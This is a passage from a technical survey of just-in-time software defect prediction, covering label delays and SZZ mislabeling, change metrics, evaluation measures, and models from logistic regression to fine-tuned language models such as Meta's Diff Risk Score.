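| Added lines only | 0.637 | 0.596 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.769 |

Every predictor scores highest on Macro-F1 under the random split. Under that split, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, clearly beats a model that only counts added lines, but the two score about the same online. The random split lets models train on future commits, which helps the line-counting model less because it has only one input to learn from. The online models also began with only 5% of each project's history, which may explain some of the difference.

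A model can train on information from the future even when the commits are in chronological order. For example, a model meant to reflect what was known on April 1 might train on a March commit labeled defective because of a bug found in June. According to Cabral and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that ignoring this label delay makes predictors look better than they are.

Wrong labels matter less in the test set than in training. *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) examined how much commits wrongly labeled clean distort measured performance in 13 GitHub projects. Estimated and true performance always differed by less than 3%, with a median below 1%, and even a waiting time of 15 days gave reliable results. Retrospective studies collect all the labels at once, so only the newest commits are as young as the waiting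 time allows, and most have had far longer for their defects to be found.

A team that monitors a predictor in daily use labels a commit clean if no defect has been found by the end of the waiting time. These labels can be wrong, because a defect may be found later. An earlier study by Song and Minku found that the choice of waiting time significantly affected the validity of the results in this setting. Training in daily use relies on the same labels.

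### A predictor that grows with the project

Hesamolhokama and colleagues built KG-Commit, a predictor that stores a project's history as a graph and adds each commit as it arrives. The graph connects each commit to its author, the files and code structures it changes, and the words in its message and code. The system attaches the commit's label once it becomes available.

KG-Commit scores a new commit using labeled commits nearby in the graph, such as those that changed the same files. It also spreads risk along longer chains of connections. A logistic regression combines the results with a score for the words in the commit and with information about related files, including files that import the changed ones. The import information could help in the Config.java example, where moving one file broke another.

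KG-Commit reached an average Macro-F1 of 0.704 in the online test. The best earlier method, JITLine, which uses change metrics and words from the code, reached 0.674. KG-Commit's AUC was also higher, at 0.809 against 0.792, but that difference was not statistically significant. Processing a commit took about 1.3 seconds, so the extra context doesn't delay the score much.

However, the online test was easier than daily use. It hid the labels of the latest 50 commits and then revealed them. Judging by the average time between commits, 50 commits take about 10 days in the busiest project, Camel, and less than 90 days in nine of the 11 projects. The revealed labels were also final, so a defect that developers found years later could count as known within weeks. The models never had to learn from a commit labeled clean only because developers had not yet found its defect.

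Hesamolhokama and colleagues varied the gap from 0 to 200 commits, using a version of KG-Commit without information about related files. Performance hardly changed in most projects, which suggests that a short delay in correct labels does little harm. The experiment did not test the effect of commits being wrongly labelled clean after a waiting time.

Retraining every 200 commits instead of every 25 reduced Macro-F1 in the smaller projects, by 0.168 in Zeppelin, 0.089 in Zookeeper and 0.057 in Spark.

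### Getting some labels sooner

Another approach is to look for defects right after the commit instead of waiting for users to find them. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers inspect the commits most likely to be defective. The results can train the model at once, but each inspection takes a developer's time.

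*Just-In-Time Quality Assurance with Assistance of Automated Defect Prediction and Code Testing* (Tian, Song and Su, 2026) describes AuDITee, which replaces the developers with automatically generated tests. If the predictor flags a commit as defect-inducing, a tool generates tests for the changed code and runs them. If a test fails, the system immediately labels the commit defect-inducing and trains the predictor on it. If the tests pass, the system does not label the commit clean, because the tests may have missed the defect. That commit and all untested commits go through the usual waiting time.

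Tian and colleagues tried this on 43,011 commits from five Java and Python projects. They compared AuDITee with a system that also ran tests but updated its predictor only with labels from the waiting-time method. The early labels raised average recall from 55% to 63%, while precision fell from 70% to 68%. Recall rose from 28% to 42% in one project, the online shopping platform Broadleaf, but did not rise in another, Fabric8.

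Only commits that the predictor flags as defective get early labels. If it misses a new type of defect, those commits go untested and their labels arrive as late as before. A second version, AuDITee-RL, uses reinforcement learning to choose which commits to test. The reward is 1 when a test finds a defect, −0.5 when a test finds nothing, and −1 when a skipped commit later proves defective. Average recall rose to 67% with fewer tests. This figure measures the predictor and the tests together, because a failed test can override a prediction of "clean".

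The generated tests treat the previous version of the code as correct and fail if the new version behaves differently. In the invoice project, a test that used a date on the 31st would have failed on April 2, so the defect-inducing commit would have received its label that day instead of 75 days later. But if no test had caught the error then, a test generated from the faulty version could fail on June 16, when the developer restored the correct date, and the repair would be labeled defect-inducing.

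Tian and colleagues also relabeled commits in their evaluation data as defect-inducing whenever a test failed. A false alarm from a test would count as a real defect in that data, so the reported gains may come partly from checking test results against themselves.

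## How a model scores a commit

The oldest predictors calculate a commit's risk score from a few measurements, such as its size and its author's experience. Later ones also use the commit message and the changed code. The extra input has helped less than one might expect, and a model that only counts added lines has beaten several complex ones.

### Fourteen change metrics

Kamei and colleagues described each commit with 14 change metrics in five groups. A script can calculate all of them from the project's records without analyzing what the code does.

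| Group | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems | Number of top-level directories that the commit touches |
| Diffusion | Directories | Number of directories that it touches |
| Diffusion | Files | Number of files that it touches |
| Diffusion | Entropy | How evenly the changed lines spread over those files |
| Size | Lines added | Number of lines that the commit adds |
| Size | Lines deleted | Number of lines that it deletes |
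| Size | File size | Number of lines in the touched files before the commit |
| Purpose | Fix | Whether the message marks the commit as a bug fix |
| History | Developers | Number of people who changed the touched files earlier |
| History | Age | Average time since the last change to each touched file |
| History | Unique last changes | Number of different commits that last changed those files |
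| Experience | Total experience | Number of earlier commits by the author |
| Experience | Recent experience | The same count, with less weight on older commits |
| Experience | Subsystem experience | Number of the author's earlier commits to the touched subsystems |

The groups reflect ideas about where defects come from. A developer who changes many parts of a system has to keep track of all of them, and a large commit has more places where an error could go unnoticed. Bug fixes count as risky because they touch files that have already had defects, and such files tend to have more. Experienced authors should make fewer mistakes.

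A commit's age is the average time since developers last changed the files it touches. If it touches three files that were last changed three, five and four days ago, its age is four days. If one earlier commit last changed the first file and another last changed the other two, the commit has two unique last changes. For recent experience, each of the author's commits counts as 1/(n + 1), where n is how many years ago the author made it. An author with three commits this year, four last year and three the year before gets 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

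Entropy comes from information theory. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the changed lines in each file, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Suppose a commit changes 30 lines in three files, with 15 in the first, 9 in the second and 6 in the third. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

H = 0.5 × 1.000 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.49 bits

If 28 of the 30 lines were in one file and one was in each of the other two, the entropy would be 0.42 bits. An even split of ten lines per file gives the maximum for three files, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Kamei and colleagues divided by this maximum to compare commits with different numbers of files, which turns 1.49 bits into 0.94.

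Several metrics measure nearly the same thing. Commits that touch many files usually touch many directories, and authors with many commits usually have many recent ones. Kamei and colleagues therefore dropped the number of directories and recent experience from their model. They also divided the lines added and deleted by the file size, so that ten new lines count for more in a short file than in a long one. They took logarithms of every metric except the yes-or-no fix metric, because most commits are small and a few are very large.

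In the open-source projects, commits that touched more files or fixed a defect were riskier, and commits to files that nobody had changed for a long time were safer. In the commercial projects, the diffusion metrics mattered most consistently.

### From metrics to a score

Logistic regression multiplies each metric by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1:

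z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

s = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Take an invented model with a single input:

s = sigmoid(−3 + 0.005 × lines added)

A commit that adds 100 lines has a z of −2.5 and a score of 0.076, while one that adds 400 lines has a z of −1 and a score of 0.269. Every additional 100 lines multiplies the odds of a defect, s/(1 − s), by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The score never exceeds 1, however large the commit.

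Training searches for the weights that give the smallest total penalty over all the labeled past commits. The penalty for each commit is −ln(s) if its label is defect-inducing and −ln(1 − s) if its label is clean. For the 400-line commit, the penalty is 1.31 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

The invented model gives every one-line commit a score of 0.048, whatever the line does. In the invoice project, the faulty line `start_day=min(issue_day,30)` would get the same score as a correct line in its place. Adding Kamei and colleagues' other metrics would not help, because both versions would have the same author, file and history. Such a score reflects the circumstances of a change, so it can identify commits that tend to go wrong but cannot distinguish a correct version of the same small change from a faulty one.

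### Measuring how good a score is

A team has to choose a cut-off score to sort commits into risky and safe, and precision and recall both depend on it. Kamei and colleagues used 0.5. They also reported the AUC, which measures performance across all cut-offs by comparing the score of each defect-inducing commit with that of each clean one.

Suppose a model gives two defect-inducing commits scores of 0.60 and 0.20, and three clean commits scores of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a defect-inducing commit with a clean one. The defect-inducing commit has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

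The AUC gives equal weight to every pair, but a team with little time only looks at the top of the list. Recall at a fixed share of commits describes this situation better:

recall at 5% = defect-inducing commits among the riskiest 5% / all defect-inducing commits

A random 5% of commits would include, on average, 5% of the defect-inducing ones. The highest share a model can reach depends on how common defects are. If 29% of commits induce defects, the riskiest 5% can include at most 17% of those defect-inducing commits. For a rare event such as a production incident, a perfect model could reach 100%. Figures from projects with very different defect rates are therefore hard to compare.

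Effort-aware measures account for the time it takes to inspect a large commit. The usual one is the share of defect-inducing commits that a team finds by inspecting 20% of all changed lines. With Kamei and colleagues' model, which predicts defects per modified line, this share averaged 35%, with 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones.

A related measure, P_opt, covers the whole inspection instead of stopping at 20%. It takes the curve of defects found against lines inspected and compares it with the curve for a perfect order. A value of 1 means the two curves are identical. Kamei and colleagues scaled the measure so that a value above 0.5 means the order is better than random.

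Dividing the score by effort strongly favors small commits. In the invented model, the score per added line is 0.00067 for 400 lines, 0.00076 for 100 lines and 0.048 for a single line, so a team that ranked commits by score per line would always inspect the smallest first. The measure also leaves out the time it takes to open a commit and understand its purpose, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the commit's length. Someone who inspects 20% of the lines in this order may have to open most of the project's commits.

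These measures don't test whether the score is a believable probability. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would preserve the order of the commits and the AUC but worsen calibration. One can check calibration by grouping commits with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of defect-inducing commits.

Common ways of training a predictor spoil its calibration. Kamei and colleagues deleted clean changes at random from the training data until there were as many defect-inducing changes as clean ones. The model then learns from data in which half of the changes induce defects, although the real share in the open-source projects was about 20%. If the deletion was random, a simple formula corrects for it:

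real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a defect in the project / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The odds of a defect are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the project and 1 in the training data, so the real odds for a change with this score are 1 × 0.25/1 = 0.25, which is a probability of 0.2. This is the project's average risk, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags any change with above-average risk, which helps explain why most of the flagged changes were clean.

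Giving defect-inducing commits more weight in training has a similar effect. Hesamolhokama and colleagues did this for most of the models they compared, and periodically chose a new cut-off based on past commits instead of using 0.5. Adjusting the cut-off is enough to sort commits into two groups, but the scores still need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### Learning from the text of a commit

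DeepJIT, which Hoang and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the change metrics with two convolutional neural networks, one for the commit message and one for the changed code. Each network converts every word into a list of numbers, which training adjusts. It then moves small filters along the text, each covering a few neighboring words. A filter produces a high value where the text matches a pattern that was useful in training, such as the word "fix" followed by a number. The code network summarizes each changed line in this way and then combines the lines. The final layers join the two networks' summaries and use the sigmoid function to produce a probability.

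Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* that the program DeepJIT's developers released did not use the changed code, although the model's design should allow it to recognize risky code. The program replaced the changes in each file with the same label, "added_code removed_code", and used at most ten labels per commit. The network could learn little from this input except the number of changed files.

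Zeng and colleagues then built the version that the DeepJIT paper describes, which takes the real code as input, and ran both versions 16 times on two projects, Qt and OpenStack. The version with the real code had an average AUC of 0.744, lower than the 0.771 of the version with the labels.

Kurup and colleagues argue that the changed code has a lot of predictive power, citing tests in which DeepJIT achieved 85–90% of the full model's performance with code as its only input. If those tests used DeepJIT's released program, the predictive power may have come from the number of changed files.

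DeepJIT made some use of the commit messages. Zeng and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to a prediction. In one Qt commit, which DeepJIT gave an 80% probability of being defective, the words that contributed most were "task-number" and the number of a bug report. Qt developers put "task-number" before an issue number, so the word suggests a bug fix or a new feature. DeepJIT was therefore using something close to Kamei and colleagues' fix metric.

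Hoang and colleagues followed DeepJIT with CC2Vec, which processes added and removed code separately and then compares them. It combines words into lines and lines into blocks, and passes the result to DeepJIT's final layers. When Zeng and colleagues added CC2Vec to the released version of DeepJIT, the average AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.784.

In *JITLine*, Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2021) pointed out another weakness in CC2Vec's published results. CC2Vec was trained on the whole dataset, including the test commits without their labels, but a real predictor cannot train on commits that don't exist yet. When they excluded the test commits from training, CC2Vec's F1 fell by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt.

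Their own predictor, JITLine, is much simpler. It takes the change metrics and the words in the changed code, ignoring their order, and gives them to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the data. If 30 of 100 trees classify a commit as defect-inducing, its score is about 0.3. JITLine also ranks the lines of a risky commit so a reviewer knows where to look first.

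### A rival that counts lines

After finding that a file count could predict defects better than the code itself, Zeng and colleagues tried an even simpler model, LApredict. It is a logistic regression whose only input is the number of added lines, like the invented model above. They compared it with four other predictors on 310,370 commits from six projects. The table gives each predictor's AUC when trained on the same project and when trained on other projects.

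| Predictor | Input | AUC, same project | AUC, other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Change metrics | 0.673 | 0.649 |
| Deep belief network | Change metrics | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| CC2Vec | Message and changed code | 0.706 | 0.677 |
| DeepJIT | Message and file labels | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| LApredict | Lines added | 0.725 | 0.725 |

LApredict had the highest average and was the best predictor in four of the six projects. In the other two, Eclipse Platform and the programming language Go, at least one of the neural networks did better. Training DeepJIT took 15 minutes on average, while training LApredict took about a hundredth of a second.

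LApredict's two averages are identical because a logistic regression with commit size as its only input and a positive weight always ranks larger commits higher. Training changes the probabilities but not the order, and the AUC depends only on the order. Sorting commits by size, with no learning, therefore ranked them better on average than the neural networks did.

The more recent comparison by Hesamolhokama and colleagues, published in September 2026, is less favorable to LApredict. It uses the online procedure described earlier.

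| Predictor | Input | Average AUC, 11 Apache projects |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 change metrics | 0.716 |
| DeepJIT | Message and changed code | 0.720 |
| LApredict | Lines added | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 12 change metrics | 0.774 |
| JITLine | 12 change metrics and words from the code | 0.792 |
| KG-Commit | Graph of the project's history, code and messages | 0.809 |

The number of added lines is one of the 12 change metrics, yet the logistic regression with all 12 did worse than LApredict. The difference was especially large in Zookeeper and Zeppelin, which have fewer than 1,500 commits each. With so few examples, a model can easily give the extra metrics weights that reflect chance. DeepJIT, which has far more weights to learn, had the same problem. It did better than LApredict only in Camel and Groovy, and it trailed by the most in the three smallest projects.

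In this comparison, the choice of model for the 12 metrics affected the AUC more than access to the code did. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.774. A random forest can represent combinations of metrics, for example that a large commit is risky mainly when its author is new to the subsystem. Adding words from the code, as JITLine does, raised the AUC by another 0.018, and the project graph in KG-Commit added 0.017 more.

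KG-Commit also did slightly better than JITLine when Hesamolhokama and colleagues took inspection effort into account. A team that inspected 20% of the changed lines would find 65.3% of the defect-inducing commits with KG-Commit and 63.3% with JITLine. Both figures are well above the 35% that Kamei and colleagues reported in 2013, but the projects and defect rates were different, so not all of the difference is due to better models.

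### Pre-trained language models

A predictor that starts with no knowledge of programming has to learn everything from a few thousand labeled commits. Pre-training avoids this by first training a language model on a large amount of unlabeled text and code, usually to predict missing words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of labeled examples to adapt the model to a particular task.

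JIT-Fine, which Ni and colleagues published in 2022, uses CodeBERT, a model with 125 million weights that was pre-trained on code and natural language. CodeBERT takes the commit message, the added lines and the deleted lines, in that order, and converts them into a list of numbers. JIT-Fine joins this list to hand-made change metrics, and a final layer computes the probability that the commit introduces a defect. The metrics include the author's experience and the file's history, which do not appear in the changed code.

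Later work changed the pre-training or made the fine-tuning more efficient. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews several examples. Guo and colleagues compared six pre-trained models and found that they consistently beat DeepJIT and CC2Vec. Lin and colleagues pre-trained CCT5 on code changes instead of finished code. Jiang and colleagues additionally trained CodeBERT to detect whether a commit's message had been replaced with another, and reported F1 gains of more than 10%. Abu Talib and colleagues reduced the computation needed for fine-tuning by adjusting only a small number of weights.

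Kurup and colleagues' system for Amazon's streaming service uses a language model only to fill in a set of structured metrics about each change. A small conventional classifier then calculates the risk score from those metrics. This lets the system handle several programming languages without the expense of fine-tuning a large model, and engineers can check the metrics behind a score.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

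Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates the probability that a diff will cause a "SEV", its term for a serious incident such as an outage or a privacy problem. Meta designed the score to hold back the riskiest diffs at sensitive times, such as weekends and holidays. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company tried to replace a logistic regression with language models.

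Meta's engineers selected about a dozen inputs for the logistic regression from almost 100 candidates. Most resemble Kamei and colleagues' metrics, including the number of files, the relative size of the change and the author's earlier diffs. Others are specific to incidents, such as whether the file or folder had been involved in an earlier SEV and whether the code belonged to a critical service. Such a model can flag a diff that only adds comments if the diff touches a file with a history of incidents.

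Abreu and colleagues tested two generative language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both build on Code Llama, a 2023 model, with further pre-training on Meta's own code. The larger, iCodeLlama, has 34 billion weights. The smaller, iDiffLlama, has 13 billion, but its pre-training also included the company's past diffs. Each diff combines a title, a summary and a test plan with the code changes, so the model could learn how a developer's stated intention relates to the edits that follow.

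The next step was fine-tuning on incident labels. Each training example contained the diff's title, test plan and changed code, followed by a pair of special markers and a single digit, which was 1 if the diff had caused a SEV and 0 if it had not. The model learned to produce the correct digit after the markers.

To score a new diff, the system gives the model the same kind of text without the digit. A generative model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the system reads off the probabilities for "0" and "1". If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.12 and "0" a probability of 0.88, the risk score is 0.12. Abreu and colleagues preferred this to prompting the model to write a risk score, because the model would have to compose the number token by token and might use a different scale for each diff.

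They tried the models without fine-tuning too, using the language model only to convert each diff into a list of numbers, from which a small neural network learned to predict incidents. They also tested StarBERT, a general-purpose model that Meta had pre-trained on its internal documents and code and then fine-tuned for this task.

All the models were trained on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested on 181,052 diffs from July to October 2023, 305 of which had caused a SEV. The table gives the share of those 305 that each model ranked among the riskiest 5%, 10% and 50% of diffs.

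| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iDiffLlama, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning, both language models did worse than the logistic regression. After fine-tuning, iDiffLlama did better than the regression at every level and also beat iCodeLlama, which is more than twice its size. Abreu and colleagues attribute this to the pre-training on diffs. In another part of the company, whose diffs it had not trained on, iDiffLlama caught 21.9% of 160 SEVs by flagging 5% of diffs, while the logistic regression in use there caught 11.9%.

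Flagging the riskiest 5% would have meant holding back about 9,050 diffs. The fine-tuned iDiffLlama would have caught 80 SEVs this way and the logistic regression 57. Even with iDiffLlama, only about one in 113 flagged diffs caused a SEV. These are offline results, calculated from diffs that had already landed.

The score is also not a calibrated probability. Only 0.23% of the diffs in the training period had caused a SEV, so Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data to have five harmless diffs for every harmful one. After correcting for this resampling, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 1.1%. Meta only needed to rank diffs and flag a fixed share of them, so the miscalibration did not affect the results in the table.

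Meta reviews every SEV, and experts identify what triggered it, so nobody has to infer the responsible diff from the lines of a later fix, as SZZ does. Unlike SZZ labels, these labels cover only serious incidents. A diff that puts a wrong date on some invoices might never cause one, in which case a low score would be correct. In Kamei and colleagues' study, the labels for one commercial project, a telephone switching system, also came from expert investigations of failures. Only about 2.5% of that project's changes were defect-inducing, and the study's model had very low precision on it.

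### Change or surface cues

A fine-tuned model could predict defects well without representing what a change does. It may have learned only that certain function names or long conditions often appear in defective commits. Nam and colleagues designed an experiment to test this possibility and presented it at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026.

The researchers first built a dataset with more reliable labels than SZZ provides. For the defective examples, they collected changes that developers had reverted in 22 large C and C++ projects, such as Linux and Chromium. Because developers also revert sound code, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify each revert three times from the messages and the code, and kept a change only if all three results attributed the revert to a defect. This removed about half of the 6,257 candidates. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining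 changes by hand and confirmed 92.

The *ReDef* dataset contains 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes, each limited to one function. The clean changes come from the same projects and periods as the defective ones, and exclude any that a later commit to the same function appeared to repair.

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and the much larger Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion weights. They gave each model the changes in five formats. One contained only the new version of the function. A second contained the whole function with the changed lines marked, and a third contained both the old and new versions. The other two contained little more than the changed lines.

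The formats limited to the changed lines worked best, partly because about half or more of the functions were too long for a 512-token limit, and truncating whole functions often cut off the change. CodeBERT, the smallest model, had the highest F1, 0.397, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 56%. Its F1 was still 0.373 when it received only the new version of the function, with nothing to show what had changed.

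These scores are very low. Since 23.6% of the changes are defective, calling every change defective gives a precision of 23.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.381. CodeBERT's best F1 is barely higher. However, F1 understates CodeBERT's performance here, because its precision of 31% is clearly better than the 23.6% from random guessing. Qwen2.5's best precision was only 26%.

Nam and colleagues then distorted the changes. In one example, a fix replaces `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)` so that the program no longer crashes when `p` is empty. Swapping the added and deleted lines keeps the same text but turns the fix into a change that removes the check and brings the crash back. A model that captures the meaning of the change should now rate it as risky.

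They tried four distortions on CodeBERT and Qwen2.5:

| Distortion | CodeBERT, F1 before and after | Qwen2.5, F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Markers on random lines instead of changed ones | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Old and new versions swapped in half the cases | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Labels for added and deleted lines reversed | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Added and deleted blocks swapped in half the cases | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

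Hardly anything changed. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues, such as which words occur in the code, rather than what the change does. Reversing the labels is the most informative of the four tests, because it affects every change and the models had trained on correct labels. Nearly two-thirds of the clean changes in the dataset are bug fixes, which become harmful when reversed. Many of the defective changes become harmless, because the developers had reversed them in the same way when they reverted them. A model that used the direction of a change should have done much worse on this test.

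The low starting point makes the evidence weaker for Qwen2.5 than for CodeBERT. If CodeBERT had lost all its predictive ability but kept flagging the same share of changes, its F1 would have dropped from about 0.40 to 0.30, but it showed no clear decline. Qwen2.5 was only slightly more precise than random guessing to begin with, and reversing the labels lowered its precision from 25.8% to 24.3%, which removed about two-thirds of that advantage. It may have made some use of the direction of the change, but it was too weak a predictor for the test to show whether it did.

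Qwen2.5's weakness may come partly from how Nam and colleagues trained it. They made one pass through the data and adjusted only a small part of its weights, while the smaller models had six passes and full fine-tuning. None of the models received the commit message, the author's history or the rest of the project. The task was also unusually hard, because experienced developers had accepted all of these changes before some were reverted.

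Nam and colleagues left larger commercial models for future work. Claude Code's success at tracing bugs to their origin suggests that newer models can reason about changes in some settings. But tracing starts from a known bug and its fix, whereas scoring a commit's risk means predicting a defect that nobody has described yet.

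## How mislabeled commits distort the predictor

All the predictors described so far learn from recorded labels, and many of those labels are wrong. SZZ labels commits as defective when they merely touched a faulty line, and it misses some that caused the fault. When the waiting time is short, commits with undiscovered defects are labeled clean. The harm depends on which commits are mislabeled as well as how many.

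### What a predictor learns from wrong labels

Take all the commits that look identical to the predictor, and let q be their true risk, P(Y = 1 | X). Two numbers describe the labeling errors:

- a is the chance that a clean commit gets a defect-inducing label.
- b is the chance that a defect-inducing commit gets a clean label.

A commit can get a defect-inducing label in two ways. Either it introduced a defect and the labeling caught it, which has a probability of (1 − b) × q, or it is clean and got the blame anyway, which has a probability of a × (1 − q). With enough data, the predictor learns the sum of the two:

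learned risk = (1 − b) × q + a × (1 − q) = (1 − a − b) × q + a

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.30 for every commit, the learned risk is 0.6 × q + 0.10. These values of a and b are invented, as are the numbers in the examples below.

| True risk | Learned risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The order of the commits stays the same, as it does whenever a and b are constant and add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, every commit gets the same score, and if they add up to more than 1, the order reverses. A team that only wants to inspect the riskiest commits first therefore loses little from constant errors, although it needs more data to detect the smaller differences. But the score is no longer a calibrated probability. In this example it is too high for true risks below 0.25 and too low for true risks above it.

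The flattening matters more when the score is part of a reward. Adding the same a to every score does not change which of two attempts gets the higher reward, but multiplying the true risk by 0.6 makes differences in risk count for less relative to the rest of the reward. Suppose a coding agent's reward is a bonus of 0.15 for fast code, minus the defect risk. One attempt gets the bonus and has a true risk of 0.30, while another misses the bonus and has a true risk of 0.10. The safer attempt gets the higher reward under the true risks (−0.10 against −0.15), but the riskier attempt does under the learned risks (−0.13 against −0.16).

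A team that knew a and b could undo the distortion:

q = (learned risk − a) / (1 − a − b)

In practice nobody knows the two numbers precisely, and a single correction works only if they are the same for all commits.

### When the errors depend on the kind of commit

A large refactoring rewrites hundreds of lines. If someone later fixes a defect in one of them, SZZ may blame the refactoring even though the defect is older. A small change to the program's logic has the opposite problem, because SZZ misses it if a later commit rewrites its only line or if the fix merely adds code. Suppose the error rates are as follows:

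| Kind of commit | True risk | a | b | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refactoring | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Small logic change | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The logic changes are twice as risky as the refactorings, but the predictor learns to rate them less than half as risky. Suppose there are 1,000 commits of each kind. Of the refactorings, 100 introduced a defect. The labeling correctly marks 80 of these as defect-inducing, but it also marks 270 clean refactorings, for a total of 350. Of the logic changes, 200 introduced a defect. The labeling marks only 100 of these as defect-inducing, along with 40 clean ones, for a total of 140.

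More data of the same kind does not help. With 20 commits of each type, the predictor might still rank them correctly by chance, but with 100,000 its scores would converge to 0.35 and 0.14 and the order would almost certainly be wrong. A better model does not help either. Change metrics such as the numbers of files and lines let the predictor distinguish refactorings from logic changes, and so reproduce the labeling errors. A model that could not distinguish them would give both a score of about 0.25, which is uninformative but less harmful than the reversed order.

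### Four versions of SZZ on ten projects

Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, measured how much real labeling errors affect the predictor. They labeled 126,526 commits from ten Apache projects with the original SZZ and again with each of AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ. They trained separate predictors on each set of labels, using Kamei and colleagues' change metrics and three kinds of model: random forest, logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats the metrics as independent pieces of evidence.

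To compare the predictors fairly, Fan and colleagues tested them all on labels from RA-SZZ, which filters out the most noise. They checked 1,000 commits in which RA-SZZ's detection tool had found refactorings, and the tool was correct for 98.1% of them. They then ran the comparison 1,000 times, each time training on a random sample of commits and testing on the rest.

The table gives averages over the ten projects. The first two columns of figures are estimates of a and b, assuming the RA-SZZ labels are correct.

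| Training labels | Clean commits blamed | Defect-inducing commits missed | AUC, random forest | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 6% | 15% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AG-SZZ | 4% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MA-SZZ | 3% | 4% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| RA-SZZ | – | – | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Clean commits far outnumber defect-inducing ones, so even a 6% error rate can make many of the defect-inducing labels wrong. Depending on the project, 25% to 44% of the commits that the original SZZ labeled defect-inducing were clean according to RA-SZZ. Even so, training on the original labels hardly lowered the AUC. Training on the AG-SZZ labels lowered it more, but only by 1% to 4% on average.

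AG-SZZ misses so many defect-inducing commits because its trace can stop at a merge or the creation of a branch. The original SZZ does not have this problem, and MA-SZZ corrects it. Fan and colleagues conclude that a predictor can tolerate losing 15% of the defect-inducing examples but not 30%.

The drop in the predictor's AUC presumably depends on which defect-inducing commits are missed as well as how many. In the Geronimo project, AG-SZZ missed 45% of these commits, and the random forest's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.81. In OpenJPA, AG-SZZ missed only 34%, but the AUC fell further, from 0.80 to 0.75.

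The formula for the learned risk suggests another reason why the losses were small. With the average error rates, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.79 for the original SZZ and 0.66 for AG-SZZ. If the errors fell evenly on all commits, both sets of labels would compress the range of the risk scores without changing how the commits are ranked, and the AUC depends only on the ranking. The study did not measure calibration, so the scores may still have been compressed considerably.

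The clean commits that the original SZZ mislabeled as defect-inducing were significantly larger than the defect-inducing commits it missed, as in the refactoring example. As a result, reviewers who read every flagged commit would read 9% to 10% more lines in clean commits with a predictor trained on the original labels than with one trained on RA-SZZ labels.

Fan and colleagues attribute the distortion to the predictor learning to flag large commits. Their counts support this best for naive Bayes, which raised slightly fewer false alarms with the original labels, but those false alarms averaged 269 lines instead of 239. With the random forest, false alarms did not get longer but were 11% more frequent, though the predictor also caught about ten more defect-inducing commits per project.

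The study also tested two methods that rank commits for inspection under a limited budget. One, called CBS, flags risky commits and then sorts them from smallest to largest. By inspecting 20% of the lines, a team would find 49% of the defect-inducing commits if CBS trained on the original labels and 48% if it trained on RA-SZZ labels. The other, OneWay, found 41% with all four sets of labels. It uses the labels only to choose which change metric to sort by, so wrong labels do it little harm.

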